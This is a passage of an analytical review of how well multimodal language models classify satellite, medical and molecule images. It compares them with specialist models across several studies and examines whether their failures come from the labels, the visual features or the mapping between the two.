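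Gemini Pro Vision's lead over GPT-4V is less certain. Gemini left 57 of the 1,800 queries from Han and colleagues unanswered. If these count as errors, its accuracy drops to 26.3%, and sampling error could explain the remaining 2.5-point gap.

### How good are the trained models?

Zhang and colleagues list 38.0% as the best previous result on FMoW, which would put Qwen2-VL only 4 points behind the state of the art. The figure comes from *ASPEST* (2023), a paper about classifiers that pass difficult images on to a person. It is the accuracy of the starting network, before any of the paper's proposed improvements. *ASPEST* also shrank every image to 96 by 96 pixels to save computing time, which must have erased many small details.

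The standard network in WILDS is a fairer comparison. It has the same architecture, DenseNet-121, and Koh and colleagues report that its average accuracy is 53.0% on the same test years. Qwen2-VL is 19 points below that, and Gemini 1.5 is 22 points below.

CLIP also improves greatly with training on FMoW. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* compares several ways of fine-tuning the small ViT-B/16 model, including SAE-FT, which limits changes to features the model already uses. The table combines these results with those of the two DenseNets.

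| Model | Images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, average | Images from 2016–2018, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, shrunken images | 46.3 | 38.0 | – |
| DenseNet-121, WILDS | – | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 20.4 | – | 18.7 |
| CLIP, standard fine-tuning | 68.6 | – | 40.2 |
| CLIP, SAE-FT | 69.2 | – | 42.8 |

A simple penalty on changes to the features did exactly as well as SAE-FT on FMoW, so the training itself matters more than the particular method. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (2023) also found that zero-shot CLIP performed worse than trained vision models on datasets from WILDS.

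Zhang and colleagues list an accuracy of 100% on FMoW for a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained on CLIP's features. This is hard to believe, since fine-tuning a whole CLIP model gives 69%, and they do not explain it. The 100% figure should not serve as a target for MLLMs.

The choice of test images could also explain part of the specialists' lead. As on iWildCam, rare classes probably count for more in the sample of Han and colleagues than in the WILDS test set. For a rough check, we can compare CLIP ViT-B/16's scores, which were 16.1% on their sample and 20.4% on WILDS images from the earlier years. If the sample explains all of this difference, it lowers a model's score by about 4 points, far less than the MLLMs' deficit.

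### New years and other regions

The training images in WILDS date from 2002 to 2013, and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Average accuracy on the test set measures how well a specialist classifies images from later years, as *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains. Accuracy in the worst region measures the combined effect of time and place. The regions are Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and a few images belong to none of them. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes that the official evaluation excludes this "Other" group from the worst-region score but includes it in overall accuracy. Han and colleagues count six domains in FMoW, so they probably kept the "Other" group.

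Time alone has a moderate effect. The network in *ASPEST* lost 8 points between the earlier and the later years. Differences between regions are larger. The standard WILDS network scored 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa. A shortage of training images alone cannot explain Africa's low score. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that Africa has the second-smallest number of training images, and that Oceania, which has even fewer, is generally not the worst region.

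MLLMs may have been trained on satellite images from any of these years and regions, so we don't know whether the divisions mark a distribution shift for them. We could therefore learn little about how an MLLM handles unfamiliar data by comparing its scores for 2013 and 2016.

Zero-shot models may nevertheless perform more evenly across regions than fine-tuned ones. CLIP without fine-tuning scored about 2 points lower in its worst region than on images from the earlier years, keeping 92% of its accuracy. After standard fine-tuning, the same model lost 28 points and kept 59%. But the fine-tuned model was still more than twice as accurate in its worst region as zero-shot CLIP was, so zero-shot CLIP's more even performance is not much of an advantage.

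If Qwen2-VL also kept 92% of its accuracy in its worst region, it would score about 31% there. That would roughly match the standard WILDS network in Africa but still be 12 points behind the best fine-tuned CLIP. This guess is based on another model's behaviour, and MLLMs could have regional weaknesses of their own.

The landmark test in *Good at captioning, bad at counting* provides some evidence of such a weakness. GPT-4V had to identify 602 places in the United States from aerial pictures, choosing from five names for each. The four wrong names came from the same category as the right one, for example other places of worship. GPT-4V was right 67% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and generally did better in coastal states. But the landmarks cluster on the coasts, so the scores for inland states are based on few pictures.

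Some of GPT-4V's correct answers relied on clues that most land-use images lack. It identified a stadium from the word "BROWN" on the ground and Boston City Hall from its architectural style. Knowing what a building looks like from the street is of limited help with overhead images. GPT-4V failed to recognise the Nebraska State Capitol, apparently because the camera angle hid the shape of its tower.

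### Why GPT-4V did well on PatternNet and badly on FMoW

*Good at captioning, bad at counting* also tested GPT-4V on PatternNet, another collection of high-resolution images with land-use labels. GPT-4V's average F1 score was 0.71 on PatternNet, compared with 0.19 on FMoW. It scored 0.38 on BigEarthNet, where an image can have several correct labels.

The researchers attribute the good result on PatternNet to sharp images and clearly distinct labels, and the bad one on FMoW mostly to ambiguous labels. GPT-4V often mislabelled FMoW images as "Multi-unit Residential". The mistake is understandable, since a block of flats can look much like an office building or a hospital from above.

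The scores for single classes point in the same direction. GPT-4V recognised none of the 39 airport terminals. For one of the other airport labels, it found 66% of the 32 images, but only 7% of its answers with that label were correct. We can work out how often it must have given this answer:

$$\frac{0.66\times 32}{0.07}\approx 300$$

GPT-4V thus labeled about 300 images as airports, of which 21 were correct. It had evidently learned what an airport looks like, but it also gave the label to many other places. It did better on aquaculture, with an F1 score of 0.55, perhaps because fish ponds form a distinctive pattern from above.

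Resolution is a less convincing explanation for the gap between PatternNet and FMoW, because the study describes both as high-resolution. GPT-4V's F1 score was twice as high on BigEarthNet as on FMoW, even though BigEarthNet's images are coarser. These two scores are not strictly comparable, since BigEarthNet allows several labels per image and FMoW only one, but they suggest that fine distinctions between labels hurt GPT-4V's performance more than low resolution did.

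None of these three tests holds back a region, year or sensor from the MLLM. The difference between 0.71 and 0.19 therefore shows the effect of task difficulty and does not measure the effect of a distribution shift.

### Does tuning on satellite images help?

In *GEOBench-VLM* (2024), a multiple-choice benchmark, whether an MLLM with additional training on satellite images does better than a general-purpose model depends on the task. The table gives accuracy in percent for EarthDial, which its developers tuned on satellite data, and for two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL.

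| Task | EarthDial | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | 77.1 | 71.1 | 67.6 |
| Event detection, such as natural disasters | 54.2 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| Object classification | 40.4 | 58.6 | 45.6 |

EarthDial was 6 points more accurate than GPT-4o at recognising whole scenes and 7 points more accurate at detecting events, but GPT-4o was 18 points more accurate at identifying objects. Even the general-purpose Qwen2-VL was more accurate than EarthDial on objects, so tuning on satellite images evidently does not improve every kind of classification.

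LLaVA-OneVision had the best average over all the tasks, which also include counting, at 41.7%, only slightly more than twice the chance level. The 77% for scenes is consistent with GPT-4V's good result on PatternNet, but answering multiple-choice questions is easier than choosing from FMoW's 62 labels. The benchmark does not compare familiar with unfamiliar regions or years, so it cannot show whether tuning makes a model more robust to new ones.

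Another option is to divide the work between models without changing them. In *GeoVision Labeler* (2025), a vision model interprets the image and a language model then assigns the label. The paper tests this on 59 scenes from SpaceNet v7, each cut into nine patches, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains buildings. Plain CLIP classified 58.8% of the patches correctly, and every combination of models in the two-stage system did better.

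This result is better evidence of CLIP's weakness than of the effect of a distribution shift, because the test had no separate training and test locations. With only two labels, 58.8% is also an easy score to beat. For longer label lists, the researchers had GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 sort the classes of UC Merced, a collection of aerial images with 21 kinds of land use, into groups of similar meaning. The system can then choose a group and then a class within it, which keeps each list short. However, if it chooses the wrong group, it can't choose the right class.

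### Turning invisible bands into pictures

General-purpose MLLMs can also use light outside the visible range if it is shown in colours they can process. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) does this for Gemini 2.5 without further training. Gemini receives six images of each scene, a list of possible labels, and an explanation of how the images were made from the Sentinel-2 bands.

The first image is an ordinary colour picture. The second is a false-colour picture, which shows near-infrared light as red, red light as green, and green light as blue. Plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light, so they appear red.

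The other four images show indices, which compare two bands at every pixel. The best known is the normalised difference vegetation index, NDVI:

$$\mathrm{NDVI}=\frac{\text{near-infrared}-\text{red}}{\text{near-infrared}+\text{red}}$$

Suppose a lawn reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light. Its NDVI is (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.8. A plastic sports pitch that reflects 8% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has an NDVI of 0.23, although both look green in a normal photograph. A colour scale from red through yellow to green makes this difference visible to the model. A similar index combines green and near-infrared light to highlight water, and the last two use longer infrared wavelengths to show moisture.

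The method reduces a sensor shift by changing the input instead of the model. Gemini receives the unfamiliar measurements as coloured maps, a kind of image that also appears on the web. It still has to connect the colours to the labels, which the written explanation enables it to do.

*Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data for Multi-Modal Models with Guided Inputs and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the method with two more prompts, one of which asks Gemini to reason step by step. It tests the same Gemini 2.5 model on ordinary colour images and on the full set, so differences in training cannot affect the comparison. However, the prompts also differ, so a higher score could come partly from the additional explanation in the prompt.

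The 2025 paper applies the method to BigEarthNet and EuroSAT. Labelled examples in the prompt also raise accuracy on EuroSAT, a Sentinel-2 collection, as they do on UC Merced. Both BigEarthNet and EuroSAT cover only Europe, so they are suitable for testing whether additional bands help an MLLM there, but not whether they help in Africa, where the trained FMoW models did worst.

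## Can MLLMs classify medical images?

MLLMs have mostly been far less accurate on medical images than specialist models and doctors. The models of 2023 and 2024 beat random guessing on skin lesions, but most could not tell tumour tissue from normal tissue. In a 2025 test on difficult radiology images, GPT-5 scored 30% and radiologists scored 83%. Gemini 3.0 Pro later reached 51% on the same images.

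Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the MLLMs they tested make near-random predictions on every medical dataset. The table gives their 2025 results on five of these datasets, as accuracy in percent.

| Model | Camelyon17 (tissue) | HAM10000 (skin) | NIH-Chest (X-ray) | XCOVFour (X-ray) | CT-XCOV (CT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50.2 | 21.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.8 | 36.3 | 8.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
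| Qwen2-VL | 58.8 | 18.5 | 4.4 | 59.1 | 45.0 |
| Claude 3 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 7.5 | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 9.8 | 19.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 48.5 | 57.1 | 13.4 | 39.0 | 50.3 |
| Best published result | 94.8 | 96.5 | 29.4 | 95.5 | 93.0 |
| Stated chance level | 50.0 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

The conclusion is about right for Camelyon17 and CT-XCOV. It does not fit HAM10000, where Gemini 1.5 scored four times the stated chance level, or XCOVFour, where Qwen2-VL scored more than twice that level. But no model came close to the best published results on tissue, skin or CT images.

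### Tumours in lymph-node tissue

Pathologists examine lymph nodes under a microscope to find out whether breast cancer has spread. For Camelyon17, they outlined the tumours on ten digital slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The dataset contains about 450,000 small patches of these slides, and the model has to label each one "normal" or "tumor". The dataset tests a distribution shift between hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently, so the same kind of cell can have a different colour in another hospital's slides.

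In the study by Han and colleagues, CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V all performed close to chance. Gemini Pro Vision correctly classified 940 of the 1,766 patches it answered (53.2%), which is slightly better than chance would normally produce but too inaccurate to help a pathologist.

The models' explanations can sound expert even when the answer is wrong. The 2024 version of the study by Zhang and colleagues includes a patch of normal tissue that both GPT-4V and Gemini called a tumour. One described irregular cells with large nuclei, and the other diagnosed a specific cancer, anaplastic large cell lymphoma. LLaVA correctly answered "normal", but its explanation supported a tumour diagnosis.

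*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher accuracy on Camelyon17, also without labelled examples. GPT-4o scored 77% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71%. Several things could explain the disagreement.

Jiang and colleagues used only 100 patches, half of them with a tumour, so the 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points for GPT-4o and ±9 for Gemini. These margins are wide, but chance doesn't explain the results, because a model that guessed would get 71 or more of 100 patches right less than once in 10,000 such tests.

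Model version may explain the difference for GPT, since GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4V and may be better at this task. Gemini's results are harder to explain this way, because Gemini 1.5 scored 48.5% in the study by Zhang and colleagues. On a second, balanced sample in that study, it scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 50.0%. However, Gemini 1.5 came in several versions, so the two studies may have used different ones.

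The two prompts are almost identical, except that Zhang and colleagues also ask for a reason. The model writes this reason after its answer, so the reason itself cannot have changed the answer.

Jiang and colleagues obtained their main results with batched queries, which put many test images in one request. A model that receives dozens of images at once can compare them with each other, even if none has a label. Large batches substantially raised Gemini's accuracy on three of their datasets when the request included no labelled examples.

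Batching is the most plausible of these explanations for Gemini, and for GPT-4o the newer version may also have contributed. The choice of patches could matter too. If batching is the reason, the higher scores may not carry over to a clinic, because the test set contained equal numbers of normal and tumour patches. A real slide might contain almost no tumour, so the model would have much less to compare.

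Even at 77% accuracy, GPT-4o would misclassify 23 out of 100 patches, compared with about 5 for the specialist with the best published result.

### Skin lesions

HAM10000 contains 10,015 images that doctors took through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light. Its seven classes range from ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi) to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

It is unclear which distribution shift the dataset tests. Han and colleagues list the hospital as the domain, but the domains in Zhang and colleagues' examples include "Histopathology", "Consensus" and "Confocal", which are ways of confirming a diagnosis. Doctors tend to take tissue samples from lesions that look suspicious, so these domains may differ more in difficulty than in the camera or the patients.

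The following table compares accuracy in percent across the studies. The names of the GPT and Gemini models apply to the columns in order.

| Model | Han and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16, then ViT-L/14) | 22.6 | 21.9 | 21.9 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 16.0 | 36.3 | 36.3 | – |
| GPT-4V, GPT-4V, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 34.1 | 53.0 | 48.7 | 34.9 |
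| Gemini Pro Vision (twice), 1.5, 1.5 Pro | 33.5 | 41.0 | 57.1 | 33.3 |

The differences probably come from how often each class appears in the test images. About two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles), so a program that always gave that answer would score about 67% on the whole collection, more than any model in the table. If Zhang and colleagues kept roughly these proportions, the high scores they report could partly reflect the models' tendency to give that answer, and the 14.3% chance level would be far too low as a baseline.

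Jiang and colleagues used equal numbers of images from each class, so 14.3% is the right baseline. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored more than twice that on about 210 images, with a sampling error of only around 6 points. Han and colleagues, who also drew images from every class, found nearly the same accuracy for the older GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. Both studies contradict the claim that MLLMs are near random on HAM10000, but they suggest an accuracy of about a third is more representative than 57%.

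GPT-4V and Gemini also did better than the small CLIP model in the study by Han and colleagues. GPT-4V left 194 of the 1,800 queries unanswered and Gemini left 95. If these count as errors, GPT-4V's accuracy drops to 30.4% and Gemini's to 31.8%, still 8 and 9 points above CLIP's. LLaVA did worse than CLIP and barely better than chance.

Much of this accuracy may come from a few distinctive classes. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues with only two balanced groups, GPT-4 scored 54.4% and Gemini 53.3%, where guessing would give 50%. In the published examples, the models had to choose between melanocytic nevi and benign keratosis-like lesions, which are both often brown. Vascular lesions should be easier to recognise because they are usually red or purple. GPT-4V identified one by its red colour, but LLaVA and Gemini both mistook it for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

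Photographs of the back of the eye were even harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on FIVES, a dataset with four balanced classes. GPT-4o scored 31.7% and Gemini 25.8%, where chance is 25%. With 120 images, neither score is clearly better than guessing.

### Chest X-rays and CT scans

NIH-Chest contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software labeled them by searching the accompanying text for mentions of diseases. Gemini 1.5 chose a correct label for 13.4% of the images. Han and colleagues measured 11.9% for the older Gemini Pro Vision, 8.9% for LLaVA and 7.6% for their small CLIP model.

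Gemini did about twice as well as chance or better in both studies, but it still misclassified most images, as did the best specialist.

Jiang and colleagues used CheXpert, another X-ray collection, and scored five diseases separately, so the models did not have to give a single answer for an image with several diseases. GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 28.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 22.2%. These figures are not comparable with the accuracies on NIH-Chest. They also have no simple chance level, because the F1 score of a guess depends on how common each disease is.

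On XCOVFour, models must classify a chest X-ray as healthy or as showing COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. MiniGPT-4, one of the weakest models on everyday objects, scored 63.3%, ahead of Qwen2-VL (59.1%) and GPT-4 (19.0%). But it fell to 0.8% when the prompt explained the classes in more detail, so the 63.3% is not evidence that it can reliably classify these X-rays.

The stated chance level of 25% may also be wrong. BLIP-2, an older model, scored exactly 33.3%, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if the test had three equal classes. Answering "healthy" for every image would score 36.5% on the full collection. Qwen2-VL's 59.1% is well above all these baselines, so the claim of near-random predictions is wrong for this dataset too.

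CLIP's score of 0.0% on XCOVFour is almost certainly due to a scoring problem, since even a poor classifier would sometimes pick the right label. Han and colleagues offer a more believable comparison on a pneumonia dataset with three classes: normal, ordinary pneumonia and COVID-19.

| Model | Queries answered, of 1,800 | Accuracy on answered queries | Accuracy if missing answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
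| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1,800 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 1,800 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4V | 1,216 | 31.3 | 21.1 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 1,798 | 51.5 | 51.4 |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and GPT-4V did no better. Gemini's lead over CLIP is small enough to be sampling error. In a smaller sample of 100 images, Gemini scored 64% and CLIP 36%, but the larger sample does not support such a large advantage for the MLLM.

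For CT-XCOV, the labels may have prevented the models from doing well. The dataset contains 349 CT scans of patients with COVID-19 and 387 of patients without it, and the only choices in the prompt were "positive" and "negative". A standard prompt that asks what is in the image does not mention COVID-19. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Gemini interpreted a scan as showing signs of lung cancer, and its answer counted as wrong because the label was "negative". Someone who did not know the question was about COVID-19 might make the same mistake.

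### Drawings of molecules

The labels are even less informative in DrugOOD, the collection of molecule drawings that both broad studies used. "Active" and "inactive" record whether the molecule affected a target in a laboratory test. The drawing shows neither the target nor the test conditions, so without other information about the target, the model would have to guess it.

Like GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed at chance, scoring 50% and 48% respectively in the study by Jiang and colleagues. LLaVA scored about 62% on all four versions of the task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but 52.1% and 47.7% on the two versions that Han and colleagues tested. LLaVA's explanations do not suggest any knowledge of chemistry, since it sometimes based its answer on the colour of the bonds in the drawing.

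Han and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4V to act as a chemistry expert. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 52.5%, which they call a notable improvement, but the 1.1-point difference is within sampling error.

The best published results for DrugOOD are between 71% and 82%. Models built for this task usually receive the molecule as a graph of its atoms and bonds rather than as a picture, and they learn from many molecules with known activity, so their lead over MLLMs is due to more than better image interpretation. DrugOOD is a poor test of image classification, and averaging it with X-rays and skin lesions makes MLLMs look worse at medical imaging than they are.

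### Radiology cases that were not online

Public medical datasets are imperfect tests of newer models because their images may be in the training data and many show common diseases with obvious signs. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tried to avoid both problems. They asked radiologists at several institutions for difficult cases, and two experienced radiologists selected 50. A reverse image search found no copies in public datasets.

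Each case was an image with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach without laboratory results. The set included 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. The prompt asked for the most specific diagnosis and gave no patient history or list of labels. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. Without a list of candidate diagnoses, random guessing would score close to zero and a contrastive encoder could not take the test.

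Four radiologists, four trainees and five MLLMs took the test. Each MLLM took it three times in reasoning mode, through the website the public uses. Scores are percentages.

| Reader | All cases | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83 | 79 | 98 | 89 |
| Trainees | 45 | 57 | 58 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 22 | 45 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 35 | 22 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23 | 19 | 33 | 22 |
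| Grok-4 | 12 | 8 | 23 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The margin of error for GPT-5's accuracy runs from 20% to 42%, so the test is too imprecise to show whether GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro is more accurate. The gap between GPT-5 and the radiologists is far too large to be due to chance, and more computation did not close it. Accuracy hardly changed when Datta and colleagues varied GPT-5's reasoning effort through OpenAI's API, and it was 25% at the lowest setting.

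Datta and colleagues chose cases to separate experts from beginners, and even the trainees had trouble with them. These figures therefore do not estimate GPT-5's accuracy in everyday hospital work. Everyone would probably score higher on routine X-rays.

The result for the trainees contains an error. Their overall score is 45%, but they scored at least 53% on every type of image. Weighting the three scores by the number of cases gives

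$$\frac{24\times57+13\times58+13\times53}{50}\approx 56$$

The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of all five MLLMs, but gives 87% for the radiologists instead of 83%. The breakdown by body part also has the trainees above 50% in every category, so either the trainees' overall score or both breakdowns must be wrong.

CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, an update from the research group behind the benchmark, reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% with the same cases and prompt, a large improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro's 29%. Because of the error in the trainees' score, it is unclear whether Gemini 3.0 Pro beat them. It did if they scored 45%, but not if they scored 56%. Even with the correct figure, the test could not show which scored higher, because with 50 cases Gemini's margin of error is about 14 points in either direction.

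In RadLE 2.0, a second version of the benchmark that measures more than accuracy, the model must state its confidence and can leave a case to a human. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, many models gave wrong findings with full confidence. Han and colleagues had a more favourable impression of GPT-4V in 2023, noting that it gave moderate confidence scores for medical images and often recommended further tests. However, they based that impression on individual examples, and a cautious tone does not show that a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

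### When the question includes a case history

Many medical benchmarks for MLLMs include a written case along with the image. This makes them more realistic, since doctors usually know something about the patient when they look at a scan, but a high score may be weak evidence that the model classifies images well. If the text describes a smoker with a chronic cough and weight loss, a model may suggest lung cancer without using the X-ray.

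*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) helps show how much the text contributes. It tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration correctly answered 795 of 839 multiple-choice questions (94.8%). Most of the 839 questions had no image.

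The models did worse on questions that came with an image. The researchers express this as an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for every wrong one. It was 0.33 when the models received the image and 0.11 when they did not. To see what this means, suppose a model answers 95% of the text-only questions correctly, which is 19 right answers for every wrong one. Its accuracy on questions with an image would then be

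$$\frac{0.33\times19}{1+0.33\times19}\approx 86\%\quad\text{with the image,}\qquad \frac{0.11\times19}{1+0.11\times19}\approx 68\%\quad\text{without it.}$$

The model in this example would get about 68% of the image questions right without seeing the images, and seeing them would add perhaps 18 points. These estimates are rough, because the ratios combine models of different ability and the questions with missing images may have been easier or harder than the others. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored only 34.6% on the exams as a whole, so the text must often contain enough information to find the answer.

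An accuracy of 86% on such questions is therefore compatible with the much lower scores on RadLE, where the model had only the image. A study that includes case histories can separate the two abilities by repeating the questions without the images.

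## Why do MLLMs fail on images whose features their encoders can separate?

MLLMs often fail because they do not connect their image encoder's features with the right label. The best evidence comes from tests of LLaVA and BLIP-2 on ordinary photographs. When these models named an object wrongly, a simple classifier could usually still predict the right class from their last layer, and training the models on images with class names largely removed the problem. The evidence is weaker for medical images, where the features themselves are sometimes poor. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on GPT or Gemini because the companies do not publish the models' internal features.

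### Three possible explanations

A model might mistake a melanoma for an ordinary mole for any of three reasons. It may misinterpret the word "melanoma" in the prompt. Its encoder may not capture the uneven colour that distinguishes the melanoma from a mole. Or the model may interpret the word correctly and encode the colour, but not have learned to associate them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested these explanations on medical images and drawings of molecules. They conclude that the main cause is the missing link between features and label names, which they call a "mapping deficiency". They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out misunderstood labels and poor features, so it depends on how well their tests exclude those two explanations. They also cite the gains from labelled examples in the prompt as evidence.

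### Do the models misunderstand the labels?

To test the first explanation, Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote an expert prompt for each dataset. Each prompt described the field, the aim of the study and the expertise to apply, and explained what each label means and what images with that label may look like. If the models failed only because they misunderstood the labels, these prompts should have helped. The table gives accuracy in percent from the 2024 version of the study, first with the standard prompt and then with the expert prompt.

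| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 50.8 → 55.5 | 46.2 → 43.0 | 50.2 → 50.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 36.3 → 62.1 | 53.0 → 29.1 | 41.0 → 41.0 |
| NIH-Chest (X-ray) | 8.9 → 9.7 | 5.7 → 0.0 | 7.8 → 10.4 |
| XCOVFour (X-ray) | 43.1 → 32.7 | 23.9 → 10.0 | 39.0 → 42.7 |
| CT-XCOV (CT) | 50.9 → 33.3 | 43.2 → 53.4 | 49.8 → 69.7 |

The expert prompt probably did not lower Gemini's accuracy on HAM10000, although the 2025 version reports a drop from 57.1% to 41.0%. All the expert-prompt scores for Gemini and GPT-4 are identical to those in the 2024 version, so they seem to come from the older models, while the standard-prompt scores come from newer ones. With the same version of Gemini, accuracy was 41.0% with either prompt.

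Zhang, Li and colleagues call the improvements negligible, which is fair for the averages, but some individual scores changed a great deal. Gemini gained 20 points on CT-XCOV, where COVID-19 does not appear in the standard prompt, so misunderstood labels probably caused many of its errors there.

LLaVA's 26-point gain on HAM10000 is harder to interpret. Most images in that dataset show ordinary moles, so a model could reach 62% by answering "ordinary mole" more often.

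GPT-4V's large drops in accuracy may have little to do with understanding. On one set of molecule drawings, its accuracy fell from 44.1% to 2.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-4V must mostly have refused to answer or answered in a form that did not count.

The 2025 version adds a comprehension test. GPT-4o wrote three questions about each standard prompt and ten about each expert prompt, then graded other models' answers from 0 to 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged at least 9 on all three datasets tested, while randomly shuffled answers averaged 3 or less.

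However, GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, averaged between 3.3 and 6.7, so the questions were evidently easy enough for a very weak model to get some credit. The test shows that newer models can read the prompt and answer questions about it, but not that they know what a tumour looks like under a microscope.

These results make misunderstood labels an unlikely explanation for Camelyon17, where nothing in the prompt helped much, but they do not rule it out for every dataset.

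### Are the visual features too poor?

Zhang, Li and colleagues used a linear probe on CLIP's features to test the second explanation. The probe learns a weight vector *w<sub>c</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>c</sub>* for each class, and picks the class with the highest score for the image's features *v*:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot v+b_c)$$

Zero-shot CLIP works almost the same way, but uses the vector of the label's text in place of *w<sub>c</sub>*. If a probe succeeds where zero-shot CLIP fails, the features contain the necessary information and the label vectors point in the wrong directions.

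The next table compares the two on the seven datasets in the 2025 version and gives the best published result the study lists for each. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on CLIP | Best published result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 21.9 | 84.0 | 96.5 |
| CT-XCOV | 50.0 | 83.0 | 93.0 |
| XCOVFour | 0.0 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| NIH-Chest | 5.0 | 74.0 | 29.4 |
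| FMoW | 21.1 | 100.0 | 38.0 |
| DrugOOD, split by assay | 29.2 | 76.0 | 82.1 |
| DrugOOD, split by size | 30.8 | 77.1 | 71.4 |

The probe beats the best published result on four of the seven datasets, including by 45 points on NIH-Chest. A linear classifier on general-purpose features should not be able to do this on the same test. The most likely reason is that the probe's test was easier. Its training and test images may have come from the same hospitals or regions, or its test may have had fewer classes.

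The comparison also exaggerates the gap because zero-shot CLIP's 29.2% on a two-class molecule task is probably the result of faulty scoring, like its 0.0% on XCOVFour.

HAM10000 is the most believable medical example of separable features, with the probe scoring 84.0% and zero-shot CLIP 21.9%. But the probe also learns from labelled images how common each class is, which is information zero-shot CLIP does not have. If the test images had the same class proportions as the full collection, always answering "ordinary mole" would score 67%, so the features would account for only about 17 of the 62 points between the two scores.

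Even a flawless probe on CLIP would be weak evidence about GPT-4 or Gemini, whose encoders are secret. Zhang, Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that most modern MLLMs extract visual features better than CLIP does, which is plausible, but the probe did not test it. In 2025 they wrote that the encoders of open MLLMs did about as well as CLIP, but the table gives scores only for CLIP. The table also omits Camelyon17, the dataset on which most of the models scored closest to chance.

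A good probe score does not prove that an MLLM fails because it cannot link features to words. In DrugOOD, a probe can learn from labelled examples which drawings count as "active", but the prompt alone does not give an MLLM enough information to work this out.

The results do support the narrower claim that CLIP's features contain more information about some of these classes than zero-shot classification uses. Bigger encoders did not reliably improve accuracy when Zhang, Li and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP models of different sizes on five datasets. On the camera-trap pictures of Terra Incognita, accuracy fell noticeably as size increased.

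### Where the information gets stuck

Zhang, Unell and colleagues ran a more direct test by also probing the MLLM itself. They used four collections of ordinary photographs: ImageNet, Flowers102 (kinds of flower), StanfordCars (models of car) and Caltech101 (everyday objects). The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and for CLIP ViT-L/14, LLaVA's image encoder.

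| Method | ImageNet | Flowers102 | StanfordCars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, open answer | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA, most probable label after correction | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 85.6 |
| Linear probe on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 97.3 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 | 97.6 |
| LLaVA, open answer after fine-tuning | 85.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 | 97.5 |

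The researchers first tested whether poor prompts caused the failures. Rewording the prompt changed LLaVA's ImageNet accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Asking LLaVA to think step by step raised its accuracy on flowers from 10.2% to 18.1%, still far below CLIP's 76.0%. GPT-4 Turbo gained less than 2 points on ImageNet from the same instruction.

Shorter label lists helped more. LLaVA scored 46.6% when choosing among 100 ImageNet classes and 94.3% when choosing between two. But CLIP scored 92.7% and 99.8%, so LLaVA still made far more errors with only two options.

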